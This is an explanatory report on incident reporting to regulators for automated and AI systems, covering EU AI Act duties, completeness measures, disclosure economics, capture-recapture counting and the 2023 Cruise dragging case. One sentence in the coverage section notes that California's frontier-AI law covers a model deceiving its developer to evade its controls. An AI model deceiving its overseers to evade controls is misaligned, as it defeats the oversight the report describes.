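# How companies report incidents with automated systems to regulators, and what gets left out

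## What an incident report is and how evidence goes missing

An incident report is the account a company gives a public authority after something it makes or runs has hurt someone, caused damage or come close to doing so. Airlines, nuclear plants and makers of medical devices have filed such reports for decades, and lawmakers are now writing similar requirements for companies that build and run AI systems. The authority uses the reports to decide whether to investigate, order a fix or warn the public. It usually depends on the company for the facts, because the company has the recordings.

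In an invented case, a grocer delivers orders with small wheeled robots bought from a manufacturer. One evening a robot knocks a man down at a kerb, stops, and four seconds later drives forward over his hand. The man remembers little except the fall. A woman across the street saw him on the ground but missed the impact, and the hospital has an X-ray of two broken fingers. Only the grocer has the robot's video, which shows the whole incident.

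The grocer is the operator, the organisation that runs the automated system. The manufacturer is the developer, the organisation that built it. Often one company is both, as when a robotaxi firm runs its own cars. The regulator, here a national safety agency, can demand an account of the incident but did not witness it.

The EU's AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence, uses different terms. The definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page make the grocer a "deployer", a body that uses an AI system under its own authority, and the manufacturer a "provider". Earlier drafts of the Act said "user" instead of "deployer" (Yesiltuna, 2026). The Act also uses "operator" as an umbrella term for providers, deployers, importers, distributors and a few others. Both companies are therefore operators under the Act, so "deployer" is the closer match for the grocer's role.

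### The parts of a reporting rule

Whether the agency learns what happened to the man's fingers depends largely on how the reporting rule is written. A full rule specifies who must report and which events require a report, known as the trigger. It sets a deadline, lists what the report must contain, and requires the company to preserve the evidence and update the report as it learns more. It also makes someone responsible for checking, sets penalties for failing to report or reporting falsely, and specifies how much the public can read.

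Actual rules tend to require less, and many are not binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined provisions in four areas of AI governance, including the reporting of serious incidents. Across the four areas, only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law.

The AI Act's rule on serious incidents illustrates most of the parts. If the law classes the robot as "high-risk", a category that brings extra obligations, the rule on the European Commission's *Article 73* page requires the provider to report any "serious incident". In the story, the provider is the manufacturer, which doesn't have the video. A serious incident is a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious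 harm to property or the environment. A company employee will be the first to decide whether two broken fingers count as serious harm to health.

The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and at the latest 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit drops to ten days for a death and two days for incidents affecting critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete report first if it follows up with a complete one. It must also investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

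The grocer, as the deployer, also has duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatically generated logs that it controls for at least six months. The robot's video may not count as such a log.

The European Parliament (2026) voted in June to delay these high-risk obligations until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and until later for AI embedded in products as a safety component. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

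The rules on what a report must contain cause plenty of trouble. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared reporting templates in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The European Commission's template requires a start date, an end date and a detection date but doesn't define them. The grocer could give the end date as the day an engineer fixed the robot or the day the man's hand healed. A January 2025 proposal from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, would require much more at the outset, including technical data, the severity of the harm and the surrounding context. A long form filed in the first week will contain guesses, so Sidhu and colleagues propose that the company mark dates and figures as known, estimated or unknown, and link later reports to the first with a shared reference number.

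The reporting described so far is mandatory. In an earlier paper, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), CSET proposed combining it with voluntary reports from organisations and reports from citizens. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that mandatory duties typically fall on businesses, while users and the public may report if they wish. The man with the broken fingers could write to the agency himself, and so could the woman across the street. Most reporting of AI incidents is still voluntary, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). A voluntary system can bring in reports of events that no rule covers, particularly if it promises confidentiality, but it can't require anyone to report.

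Telling the regulator is also separate from telling the public. The grocer might send the agency the full video in confidence and tell the local paper that a robot "made contact with a pedestrian". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national policies, scores countries separately on whether the law requires incident reporting, whether arrangements exist for sharing incident information with other institutions or the public, and whether officials have published any record of specific incidents they received or handled. Article 73 does not require anyone to publish a report.

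### Coverage, content and timeliness

People can mean different things when they call a set of reports "complete." Coverage is the share of incidents meeting the trigger that the company reported. Content completeness is whether a single report contains the material facts that the company knew or could have found out. Timeliness is whether the report arrived within the rule's deadline.

Agencies that manage ordinary safety data make similar distinctions. *Traffic Records Data Quality Management Guide* (Osbourn, Ruiz and colleagues, 2024), written for the US road-safety agency NHTSA, separates external completeness (the percentage of known incidents that are in the database) from internal completeness (records with no missing entries). In its 2001 guidelines on disease surveillance, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) calls coverage "sensitivity" and calculates it as A/(A+C),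 where A is the number of real cases the system caught and C is the number it missed.

Suppose the grocer's robots have 40 collisions in a year that meet the trigger, and it reports 30 of them. Coverage is 30/40, or 75%. Of the 30 reports, 27 beat the deadline (90%) and 24 contain every material fact (80%). An official who has only the reports can calculate the 90% from their dates, if the dates are accurate. She needs the videos to calculate the 80%, and she can't calculate the 75% without learning of the ten collisions the grocer didn't report. The agency ends up with a complete report on 24 of the 40 collisions. Between 21 and 24 of those reports are also on time, depending on how many of the late reports are incomplete.

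The CDC's advice on measurement faces the same problem. Counting blank or "unknown" answers on a form is easy, but judging whether the answers are complete and valid may take a special study that compares them with the true values, and measuring sensitivity usually takes data from outside the system. The US truck-safety agency had such outside data only for fatal crashes. Its *State Safety Data Quality (SSDQ) Measures* rated each state on whether crash records had complete driver and vehicle information, on timeliness, and on how many fatal crashes the state had reported compared with the number in a separate national register of road deaths.

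The grocer could fill in every box on the form and still leave out the robot's second movement. A report can also meet its deadline and still come too late. The CDC cites a study in which health officials typically learned of a case of shigellosis, a contagious gut infection, 11 days after symptoms began. That would have met a two-week deadline, but by then the patient could have infected others, who could have infected still more people.

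### How evidence goes missing

Each row below changes one thing about the robot story. The last column gives the measure that would show the loss, if anyone could calculate it.

| What happens to the evidence | In the robot's case | What suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Never recorded | The camera saves video only while the robot is moving, so the four-second stop is a blank. | Content |
| Never noticed | The robot logs a bump, no alarm sounds, and nobody at the grocer opens the video. | Coverage |
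| Outside the trigger | The man gets up with bruises, and the rule covers only serious harm. | Nothing |
| Filed late | The report arrives on day 40, against a limit of 15. | Timeliness |
| Filed with a material fact left out | "The robot touched a pedestrian and stopped." It did, and then it started again. | Content |
| Redacted from the public version | The agency reads about the second movement; the public copy has a black bar there. | Nothing in the agency's record |
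| Destroyed or overwritten | The server wipes the video after 30 days, on schedule. | Content, and any later check |

Coverage statistics don't capture the gap in the third row. A company can report every incident that meets the trigger and still leave the regulator unaware of most of what its machines do. Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, often fall into this gap. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident rests mainly on harm that has already happened. California's law on frontier AI also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, if that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Small harms can also go unreported, even when they share a cause, such as fifty pedestrians bruised because of one faulty brake. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the Californian and EU regimes that found no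 mechanism for adding up related incidents that each fall below the threshold.

Some incidents go unnoticed, and automated monitoring catches fewer of them than one might hope. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. People are likely to complain about an obvious physical injury, but someone who loses a job interview because of a faulty screening program may never suspect it.

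Logs can also be deleted on a schedule. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan argue that investigators of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers) need logs of prompts, actions and reasoning, which developers and deployers may hold but outsiders lack. When they wrote, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. There are good privacy reasons for this, but if harm comes to light after six weeks, the log may already be gone. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it when an investigation needs them. They want the initial period to be longer for agents that do riskier work,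 such as helping with financial decisions.

Redaction also has legitimate uses, since logs contain names, addresses and private conversations. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports include redacted logs while the company keeps the full logs available for investigators. Redaction becomes a problem when the company decides what to redact and benefits from what is hidden. Selective evidence is evidence that an interested party has chosen, cut, delayed or redacted, though every part of it may be true. The sentence about the robot touching a pedestrian and stopping is a small example, and it would pass a fact-check that looked only at its wording.

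### Concealment, failure and lawful silence

Suppose the agency later learns that the grocer's report left out the second movement. This could have happened in at least three ways. A manager may have watched the video and cut the last seconds before sending it. The grocer's software may have exported only the ten seconds around the first impact, and nobody thought to watch the rest. Or the form may have asked only for "the initial contact", so the grocer reported only that.

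The agency's file looks the same in each case, but each case needs a different remedy. To deal with the manager, the agency needs penalties, protection for employees who speak up, and its own access to the raw video. For the export software, a longer clip and a rule that somebody watches it would help more than a fine. In the last case, the grocer has broken no rule, and the form needs to change. A regulator that treats every gap as a lie will punish clumsy companies and teach the rest to write less down. But if it treats every gap as a glitch, it will keep asking for better software even when a manager is leaving evidence out on purpose.

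The boundaries are unclear in practice because a company can choose not to find out about an incident. The AI Act's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. Read literally, this gives a grocer who never reviews collision videos more time than one who reviews them every morning. The reason for a short retention period can also be unclear. A company may delete data after 30 days to protect privacy or save on storage, or its legal department may have left the policy in place because it is convenient. Determining the reason requires emails, access records and testimony about who watched what and when, and most of that evidence also belongs to the company.

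In any real case, it therefore matters what was missing and how anyone found out. People often find out through an independent channel, meaning a source the reporting company does not control, such as the police, a hospital, an inspector or the victim. In the robot story, a doctor might notice tyre marks on the man's hand, which a simple fall would not explain. If thick gloves had prevented those marks, the agency would have had a seemingly complete report of a robot that stopped, and no reason to ask for the video.

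## Why a truthful report can mislead, and how missing reports are counted

The agency accepted the grocer's one-sentence report without asking for the robot's video. A more suspicious official might have reasoned that the grocer has a camera on every robot and would have sent the video if it helped the company's case, so the video is probably damaging. Economists have shown that, in theory, this suspicion can push a company to reveal everything, even if no law requires it.

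### Reading silence as the worst case

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked what a law that forces sellers to disclose would add to a law against lying. In one of his examples, a seller has closed boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box, and the buyers know that he knows. He can say nothing or be vague, but he can't lie. If he says nothing about a box, a buyer can conclude that it is empty, because if it held three apples, he could have said "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six. He gains nothing by being vague, so he gives the true number.

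The argument also works for incidents. In a simple example, harm ranges from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The agency knows that an incident happened and that the company has video of it, and the company wants the agency to think the harm was small. If companies never showed their videos, the agency would assume the average harm, 0.5. Any company whose incident was milder than that would do better to show its video. Once those companies do, the undisclosed cases average 0.75, so companies with harm between 0.5 and 0.75 show their videos too, and the average rises to 0.875. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst case is left.

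Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result and had regulators in mind as well as shoppers. In his model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything relevant. If the agency reasoned like this buyer, "The robot touched a pedestrian and stopped" would not mislead it, because the official would assume that the robot then did the worst thing consistent with that sentence.

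Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the items. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item shown. Similarly, if an incident form had room for only three still images, the grocer would send the three most favourable to it, all of them genuine. A sceptical official would assume that the other images were no more favourable, but still wouldn't learn what they show.

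Full disclosure depends on the strong assumption, spelled out by Milgrom, that the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested that one could drop this assumption by making the number of items random and impossible to verify, but he didn't pursue the idea.

### When the evidence may not exist

Sometimes a company really has nothing to show, for example because the robot's camera failed or the server wiped the file. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, wanted to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the earnings. The unravelling stops in the case he studied because, as *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes it, a manager without evidence can't prove having none, so a manager with evidence can pretend to have none.

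Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* works through the model for share prices, and it applies to harm with little change. Harm is still spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the company has evidence, such as a video, with probability p. The agency knows p but can't tell whether the company has evidence in any one case. The company shows its evidence when the harm is below some threshold t and otherwise keeps quiet.

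If p = 0.75, the company has video of 75 out of 100 incidents. Suppose it hides the worst third of those 75, which is 25 incidents with an average harm of 5/6. Another 25 incidents have no video, and their average harm is 1/2. The agency can't tell these two groups apart, and the average harm across all 50 incidents is 2/3. A company therefore looks better showing its video if the incident's harm is below 2/3, such as 0.6, and withholding it if the harm is above 2/3, such as 0.9. At 2/3, both choices look equally bad.

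For any p, the expected harm given silence is (1 − pt²) / (2(1 − pt)). Setting this equal to t gives pt² − 2t + 1 = 0, whose solution between 0 and 1 is t = (1 − √(1 − p)) / p. As p approaches 1, t also approaches 1, and in the limit the company discloses everything.

| Chance that evidence exists (p) | Company discloses harm below (t) | Disclosed, per 100 incidents | Hidden | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
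| 36% | 0.56 | 20 | 16 | 64 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 96% | 0.83 | 80 | 16 | 4 |
| 99% | 0.91 | 90 | 9 | 1 |

Raising p from 36% to 75% increases the number of hidden incidents, because the company has more evidence to hide. Disclosure rises faster, though, and above 75% the number of hidden incidents falls. As p rises, silence is also more likely to mean that the company is hiding evidence, a general effect that *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) derives for a single sender. In the table, one silent case in five conceals evidence when p is 36%, and nine in ten do when p is 99%. Even at 99%, the company withholds the worst 9 of the 99 incidents it has evidence on, because one camera failure in a hundred incidents is enough to give it an excuse for silence.

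The company in the model never lies, so a stricter ban on lying wouldn't make it release any hidden videos. An order to hand over all evidence should work better, but to enforce it the agency has to show that there was something to hand over. If a rule ensures that the evidence exists and lets the agency confirm this, the company can't claim it had nothing to hand over. Airliners carry flight recorders under such a rule. For the grocer, the rule might require a camera that never switches off and an automatic notice to the agency whenever a robot saves a collision file.

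A company can also use this excuse when it withholds only part of its evidence. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* describes later models in which the sender holds an unknown number of items and can disclose any subset. A grocer that sends two camera files may have only those two, or it may have five. The agency therefore can't judge whether the report's content is complete, even with evidence attached.

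Unravelling can fail even when everyone knows the evidence exists, if disclosing it is costly. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) traces this result to work by Jovanovic and Verrecchia in the early 1980s. If releasing a video hurts the company as much as an extra 0.1 of apparent harm on the scale used here, the company hides the worst fifth of its incidents. Smith thinks costs are the likelier explanation for silence where managers clearly have the information. His examples include companies that redact contracts they must file with the US securities regulator.

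Competition can give an AI developer a reason to withhold a warning. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence that its system has a dangerous capability. A public warning helps others defend themselves, but it is also a sign to a rival that the laboratory is ahead, and the rival may speed up. In the model, the most advanced laboratories lose the most from this, so they withhold warnings more often.

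In practice, missing reports are hard to classify. Microsoft never published a public report on the 2023 incidents with Bing Chat, its AI web-browsing assistant, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). An outsider can't tell from this whether Microsoft found something bad, found little, or didn't think a report was worth the trouble.

Smith cites an estimate by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that managers publish bad forecasts more often than voluntary-disclosure models predict. The basic models assume that managers care only about the short-term share price, and Smith suggests that fear of lawsuits or wanting a reputation for openness may explain the difference. A company that expects the police to find its video anyway also has a reason to hand it over first.

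### How people read silence in experiments

The models also assume that the reader is exactly as suspicious as the situation warrants. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this assumption with a simple game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* One player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it truthfully or leave the message blank. The other player, the receiver, guessed the number. The receiver earned more for a more accurate guess, and the sender earned more for a higher one. If everyone reasoned as Grossman's buyers do, a blank message would mean the number was 1.

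Senders disclosed the favourable numbers and withheld the unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough when a number was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback.

Suppose the agency in the incident example is trusting and treats every silent case as average, with a harm of 0.5. The company then hides everything it can above 0.5. At p = 0.75 it hides between 37 and 38 incidents per 100, compared with 25 under a sceptical agency. At p = 1 it hides 50, while a sceptical agency would have seen them all. Guaranteeing that evidence exists is therefore not enough if nobody asks to see it.

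People disclose more in easier settings. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025) ran an experiment with four versions, varying the cost of disclosure and whether players decided at the same time or, in effect, one after another. Low costs and sequential decisions both reduce the number of steps a player has to think ahead, and disclosure was virtually complete when the two were combined.

An incident investigator has some advantages over a player in a laboratory game. She may have years of experience and the power to demand the video, as officials could with the footage that the robotaxi company Cruise held of a 2023 crash. But she rarely gets the feedback that makes people more sceptical. The player can learn the secret number at the end of a round, while the investigator may never find out what was on a video she didn't request.

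Partial reports seem to be harder to interpret correctly than blank ones. In the experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders could disclose several attributes separately. Senders expected receivers to become more suspicious of the missing attributes, particularly when only one was disclosed, but receivers didn't. Readers may be just as trusting of an incident form with three of its twenty boxes empty. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke found that a substantial fraction of participants took the average of the information they saw as the average of the whole, ignoring how that information was selected.

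People who want to mislead also tend to prefer this method. The senders in *Deceptive Communication* preferred evasion to a direct lie, especially when they could evade by telling part of the truth. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Spin Doctors*, found that senders used vague but true statements to fool naive receivers. When the experimenters allowed only precise statements, the messages became easier to interpret, but fewer types of sender disclosed anything. Silence also misled naive receivers, so the net benefit was unclear. A mandatory form can avoid that trade-off if it requires precise answers and forbids blanks, and if the agency knows a form is due.

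### Counting the incidents nobody reported

In all these games, the reader knows there is something to ask about. But an agency often doesn't know that a collision took place, so it can't draw conclusions from a company's silence about it. It can still estimate how many incidents it is missing if it has a second list from an independent channel. The method is called capture-recapture, after the way ecologists count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many in the next catch carry marks.

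Suppose a company reports 80 collisions in a year. The police have records of 50 collisions that meet the same trigger, and 40 of these also appear among the company's reports, so the company reported 80% of the collisions the police know about. If it reported the same share of all its collisions, its 80 reports are 80% of a total of 100. The formula multiplies the sizes of the two lists and divides by the overlap: 80 × 50 / 40 = 100.

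| | In police records | Not in police records |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by the company | 40 | 40 |
| Not reported by the company | 10 | 10 (estimated) |

The last cell is the only estimate, and it assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that a collision the police know about is as likely as any other to appear in the company's reports. This is doubtful for road crashes, because a crash that blocks a junction and brings an ambulance will probably be reported to both the police and the company's safety team, while a bump in a car park may be reported to neither.

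Invented figures show how large the error can be. Suppose there were 160 collisions, 60 of them conspicuous and 100 quiet. The company reports 48 of the conspicuous ones and 32 of the quiet ones. The police record 50 of the conspicuous ones, 40 of which the company also reported, and none of the quiet ones. As before, the agency has 80 company reports and 50 police records, with 40 collisions in both, so it again estimates 100 collisions and 80% coverage, although the company reported only 50% of the collisions.

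When both sources tend to catch the same crashes, the overlap is too large, so the estimated total is too low and the company looks more thorough than it is. If the sources tend to catch different crashes, for example because the company reports only when no police officer came, the total is too high and the company looks less thorough than it is. Failing to match records of the same crash also makes the total too high. If wrong dates stop a clerk from recognising 20 of the 40 shared cases, the formula gives 200 collisions and 40% coverage.

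Even without the independence assumption, coverage can't be above 80/90, or 89%, if the matching is right, because the two lists together contain 90 different collisions. If an agency suspects that both sources are more likely to include conspicuous crashes, it can treat 80% as probably too high. It could also estimate severe and minor crashes separately, or add a third list, such as hospital admissions, and check whether the overlaps agree. None of this works for a type of incident that leaves no trace outside the company.

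### What a rising count means

The number of reports an agency receives is the number of reportable incidents multiplied by coverage, the share of those incidents that companies report. Suppose a company files 40 reports one year and 80 the next. Its machines may be hurting more people, with incidents rising from 50 to 100 while coverage stayed at 80%. Or it may have had 100 incidents in both years and raised its coverage from 40% to 80% because its staff started reviewing the videos.

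Police records can help distinguish better reporting from more incidents. Suppose the police listed 50 incidents in the second year, and the company reported 40 of them. If the police also listed 50 in the first year, but the company reported only 20 of those, reporting has probably improved. If the police listed 25 in the first year, and the company reported 20 of those, incidents have probably doubled. This again assumes that police records and company reports are independent, and that the police haven't become more diligent.

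Rewards for reporting can also increase the number of reports. In Ding's model, a larger reward produces more warnings even though the chance of finding a hazard stays fixed. Over part of the range of rewards, a larger reward also makes the rival more likely to speed up after each warning, so reporting itself can raise the risk. Ding finds that voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk of a shared accident if a laboratory's only benefit from warning is a lower chance of that accident, but outside rewards can remove this guarantee.

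Even a real increase in incidents has to be compared with the distance driven. A fleet that doubles its reports while driving three times as far has become safer per mile, if it still reports the same share of its incidents. A change in which incidents must be reported can also double the count immediately. Comparisons between companies can mislead too, since a company that reviews every collision video will file more reports than an equally dangerous rival that reviews none.

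## Cruise and the pedestrian-dragging footage, 2023

The grocer's report of a robot that touched a pedestrian and stopped closely resembles one from Cruise, a robotaxi company in which General Motors (GM) held about 79 percent. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car hit a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise sent a written report to NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, about 17 hours after the crash. That report would count as a success in statistics on coverage and timeliness, but its description of the car's movements ended with the collision and left out the dragging.

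The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the most detailed account of what happened inside the company, a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. The firm's lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. The firm's clients were Cruise and GM.

### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a woman was crossing Fifth Street at Market Street against a red light. She had walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one when a human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph. The impact threw her in front of the Cruise car, which had no passenger. The Nissan's driver fled.

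Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed the next nine seconds. The Cruise car began braking a quarter of a second before it hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel ran over her. About 1.8 seconds after first touching her, the car stopped for less than a tenth of a second. It then set off again with her underneath, reached 7.7 mph, and came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after the first contact.

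The car moved again because its software got the pedestrian's position wrong. Just before the impact, only her raised leg was in view of the laser sensors that the collision software relied on, so the software placed her beside the car. It therefore began a pullover to the outermost lane instead of the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered. The car was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from detecting this. The car stopped after 20 feet because one wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a fault. Cruise had programmed its cars to travel up to 100 feet while searching for a place to pull over.

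Exponent concluded that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting her either. But an attentive human would have known that the car had hit something and would have stayed put to find out what. Cruise's technology was therefore most clearly to blame for the car's second movement.

### What Cruise knew by morning

The car sent Cruise a three-second clip almost at once and a 14-second clip three minutes later, according to the timeline in Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. The longer clip showed the Nissan hitting the woman but ended before the dragging. Cruise badly wanted people to see this clip, because the first news stories blamed its car alone and the fire department's statement didn't mention a second vehicle. One executive wrote that the company was "under siege".

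Cruise staff showed reporters a slowed-down version of the footage that stopped at about the moment the Cruise car reached the pedestrian. They also told reporters, on background, that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". Quinn Emanuel found that the people who drafted that line around midnight didn't yet know it was wrong.

Cruise was already receiving better evidence. By 2:23 a.m., its incident database held more than 100 photos and videos taken by a contractor at the scene, some showing a trail of blood along the road. The full 45-second video from nine cameras was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system notified staff only after all of the car's data had uploaded, at 6:28 a.m.

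Meanwhile, executives were discussing how much of the footage to show. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, made a four-second clip of the Nissan hitting the woman, in which the Cruise car didn't appear. David Estrada, who ran government affairs, wanted regulators to see that clip first. His colleague Prashanthi Raman asked for one ending when the woman landed in front of the Cruise car, and Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, made her a 12-second version. Raman and another colleague also argued for showing officials the longest video available. Quinn Emanuel concluded that regulators probably saw neither short clip.

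At 3:45 a.m. Wood worked out from the car's remote-assistance data that it had moved another one or two car lengths after stopping. He posted this in a chat channel with 77 employees. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car while it moved, and Wood said he believed so.

More than 100 people joined a crisis meeting at 6:00, where staff discussed the dragging. During the meeting, Gil West, the chief operating officer, messaged six other senior leaders, including Vogt, that the car had moved one or two lengths. According to Luu's transcription, Vogt replied by suggesting that they simulate what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place, which he thought "might be quite powerful".

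At 6:45 the senior leaders considered correcting the press statement but decided against it. One participant recalled that they thought editing a statement they had already agreed on would hurt their credibility. Communications staff kept showing reporters the shortened video and repeating the line about the complete stop well into the afternoon. They didn't delete that line from their talking points until 13 October, when a lawyer objected to it.

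### What officials saw and heard on 3 October

Cruise planned for Wood to outline the crash at the official briefings, play the full video and wait for questions. Employees described this as letting the video speak for itself. When six of them met to prepare for the NHTSA briefing, the deputy general counsel, Alicia Fenrick, called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team drafted an answer in case an official asked why the car had moved, and a line for Fenrick saying that Cruise had found no fault in the car's response.

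| Who, and when on 3 October | What they saw and heard | When they got the full video |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office, 9:05 or 10:05 a.m. (Quinn Emanuel gives both times) | Full video, played twice over a poor connection. Cruise didn't mention the dragging. | Didn't ask for more |
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | Video that froze and blacked out. Cruise didn't mention the dragging. | 3 October, 1:40 p.m. |
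| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Highway Patrol, 11:30 a.m. | Which video they saw is in dispute. Cruise didn't mention the dragging. | 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission, by phone, about 12:30 p.m. | A spoken summary without the dragging. | 19 October |
| City transport agency, police and fire department, 3:30 p.m. | Full video, played several times. Officials asked about the second movement and Cruise confirmed it. | Saw it in the meeting |
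| Reporters, from the night before | Shortened video and the "complete stop" line. | Not from Cruise |

The mayor's transport adviser noticed that the car moved again, according to Raman, but didn't ask about dragging. Raman said she first noticed the movement while watching with the adviser.

At the NHTSA meeting, Wood's home internet connection kept interrupting the video. At least two participants recalled that he also paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Participants then discussed whether remote staff could have detected someone trapped under the car, and somebody remarked that the last thing you'd want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath. Cruise's employees disagree about whether Wood or an NHTSA official said this first. The remark was probably about keeping the car still for the rescuers, but nobody from Cruise added that the car had already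 moved. Afterwards, staff marked the prepared answer about the second movement "[Not discussed]".

The DMV issues the permits that driverless cars need in California. Its director was at Cruise's office that morning for a meeting, arranged before the crash, about expanding the fleet in San Francisco. At 8:28, Estrada had emailed him a summary of the crash that left out the dragging. Soon after the briefing, Fenrick wrote to Raman that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved". She described this as a concern, but nobody at Cruise contacted the DMV or NHTSA to explain.

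The California Public Utilities Commission licenses paid robotaxi rides. According to its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), Jose Alvarado of Cruise phoned Ashlyn Kong, a commission analyst, and told her only that the car had stopped immediately on impact and contacted remote assistance. Alvarado said he offered to play her the full video and she declined. Kong denied that he had offered, in a sworn declaration that Quinn Emanuel quotes. Internal Cruise messages from later in October support Alvarado's account, though he wrote one of them.

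The connection finally worked in the meeting with the city agencies, and seeing the full video was enough for officials to notice the car's second movement. They asked for replays and asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise said yes. Two of the four Cruise employees in the meeting were also seeing the full video for the first time, and one compared the moment the car set off again to a "jolt of lightning".

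### The written reports

NHTSA asked companies to describe "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" on its form. Cruise assigned the form to a paralegal, who said he didn't know about the dragging. Fenrick, who did know, approved his draft. Colleagues changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian" and deleted a sentence saying that the car was undamaged, but nobody added the dragging. Some employees later told Quinn Emanuel that they thought the form covered only the collision. The employee who had set up Cruise's NHTSA reporting, who was on holiday that week, thought the dragging should have been included.

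A second report was due after ten days. The paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates, in particular on the pedestrian. One replied, "Unfortunately no", meaning that he had no news of her medical condition. The paralegal took this to mean that there were no updates of any kind, checked the incident database, and told NHTSA that there were none. He filed that report on 11 October, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, five days after *Forbes* published a story about the dragging.

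Cruise first described the dragging in a crash report on 3 November. Its chief legal officer, Jeff Bleich, had ordered the addition after GM pressed for a fuller account. One of the company's lawyers still argued that it was unnecessary because a recall notice would soon contain the same information.

Much of this looks more like error than deliberate concealment. A paralegal who didn't have the facts wrote the first report, and a misread chat message kept the second from being corrected. Fenrick's approval is harder to explain as a mistake, because she had named the missing fact as the biggest issue only hours before.

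### How the DMV learned of the dragging

*Forbes* got the story from Aaron Peskin, the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. Its reporter asked Cruise on 5 October whether Peskin was right, and Cruise chose not to answer. On 10 October the DMV asked Cruise for all footage from all nine cameras, from a minute before the car hit the woman until the police told Cruise to disable the car.

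The California DMV (2023) wrote in its suspension order that it had learned of the second movement only "via discussion with another government agency". Route Fifty's *California suspends Cruise robotaxis, and questions mount* (2023) identifies the source as federal investigators. This is plausible because NHTSA had held the full video since the afternoon of 3 October.

On 13 October, in response to the DMV's request, Cruise showed officials about nine minutes of footage from six cameras. It left out the low front views, which showed the impact and the pullover most clearly. One official objected that this wasn't the video they had seen before and asked for the nine-camera version. Cruise uploaded the 45-second video that day. Three days later, DMV and Highway Patrol officials accused the company of misleading them.

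The Public Utilities Commission requested information on 5 October, and Cruise answered on 19 October, the deadline. Cruise's written summary said the car had tried to pull out of its lane but did not mention that a woman was under the car. The full video, which Cruise sent with the summary, showed that she was.

### Which video did the DMV see?

The DMV maintains that the footage it saw on 3 October ended when the car first stopped. Several Cruise employees recalled that Wood played the full video, but one agreed with the DMV. Cruise's security staff examined Wood's computer and found that he had the full video and shorter versions. They also found that he had shared his screen for over 20 minutes, but couldn't establish which version he played.

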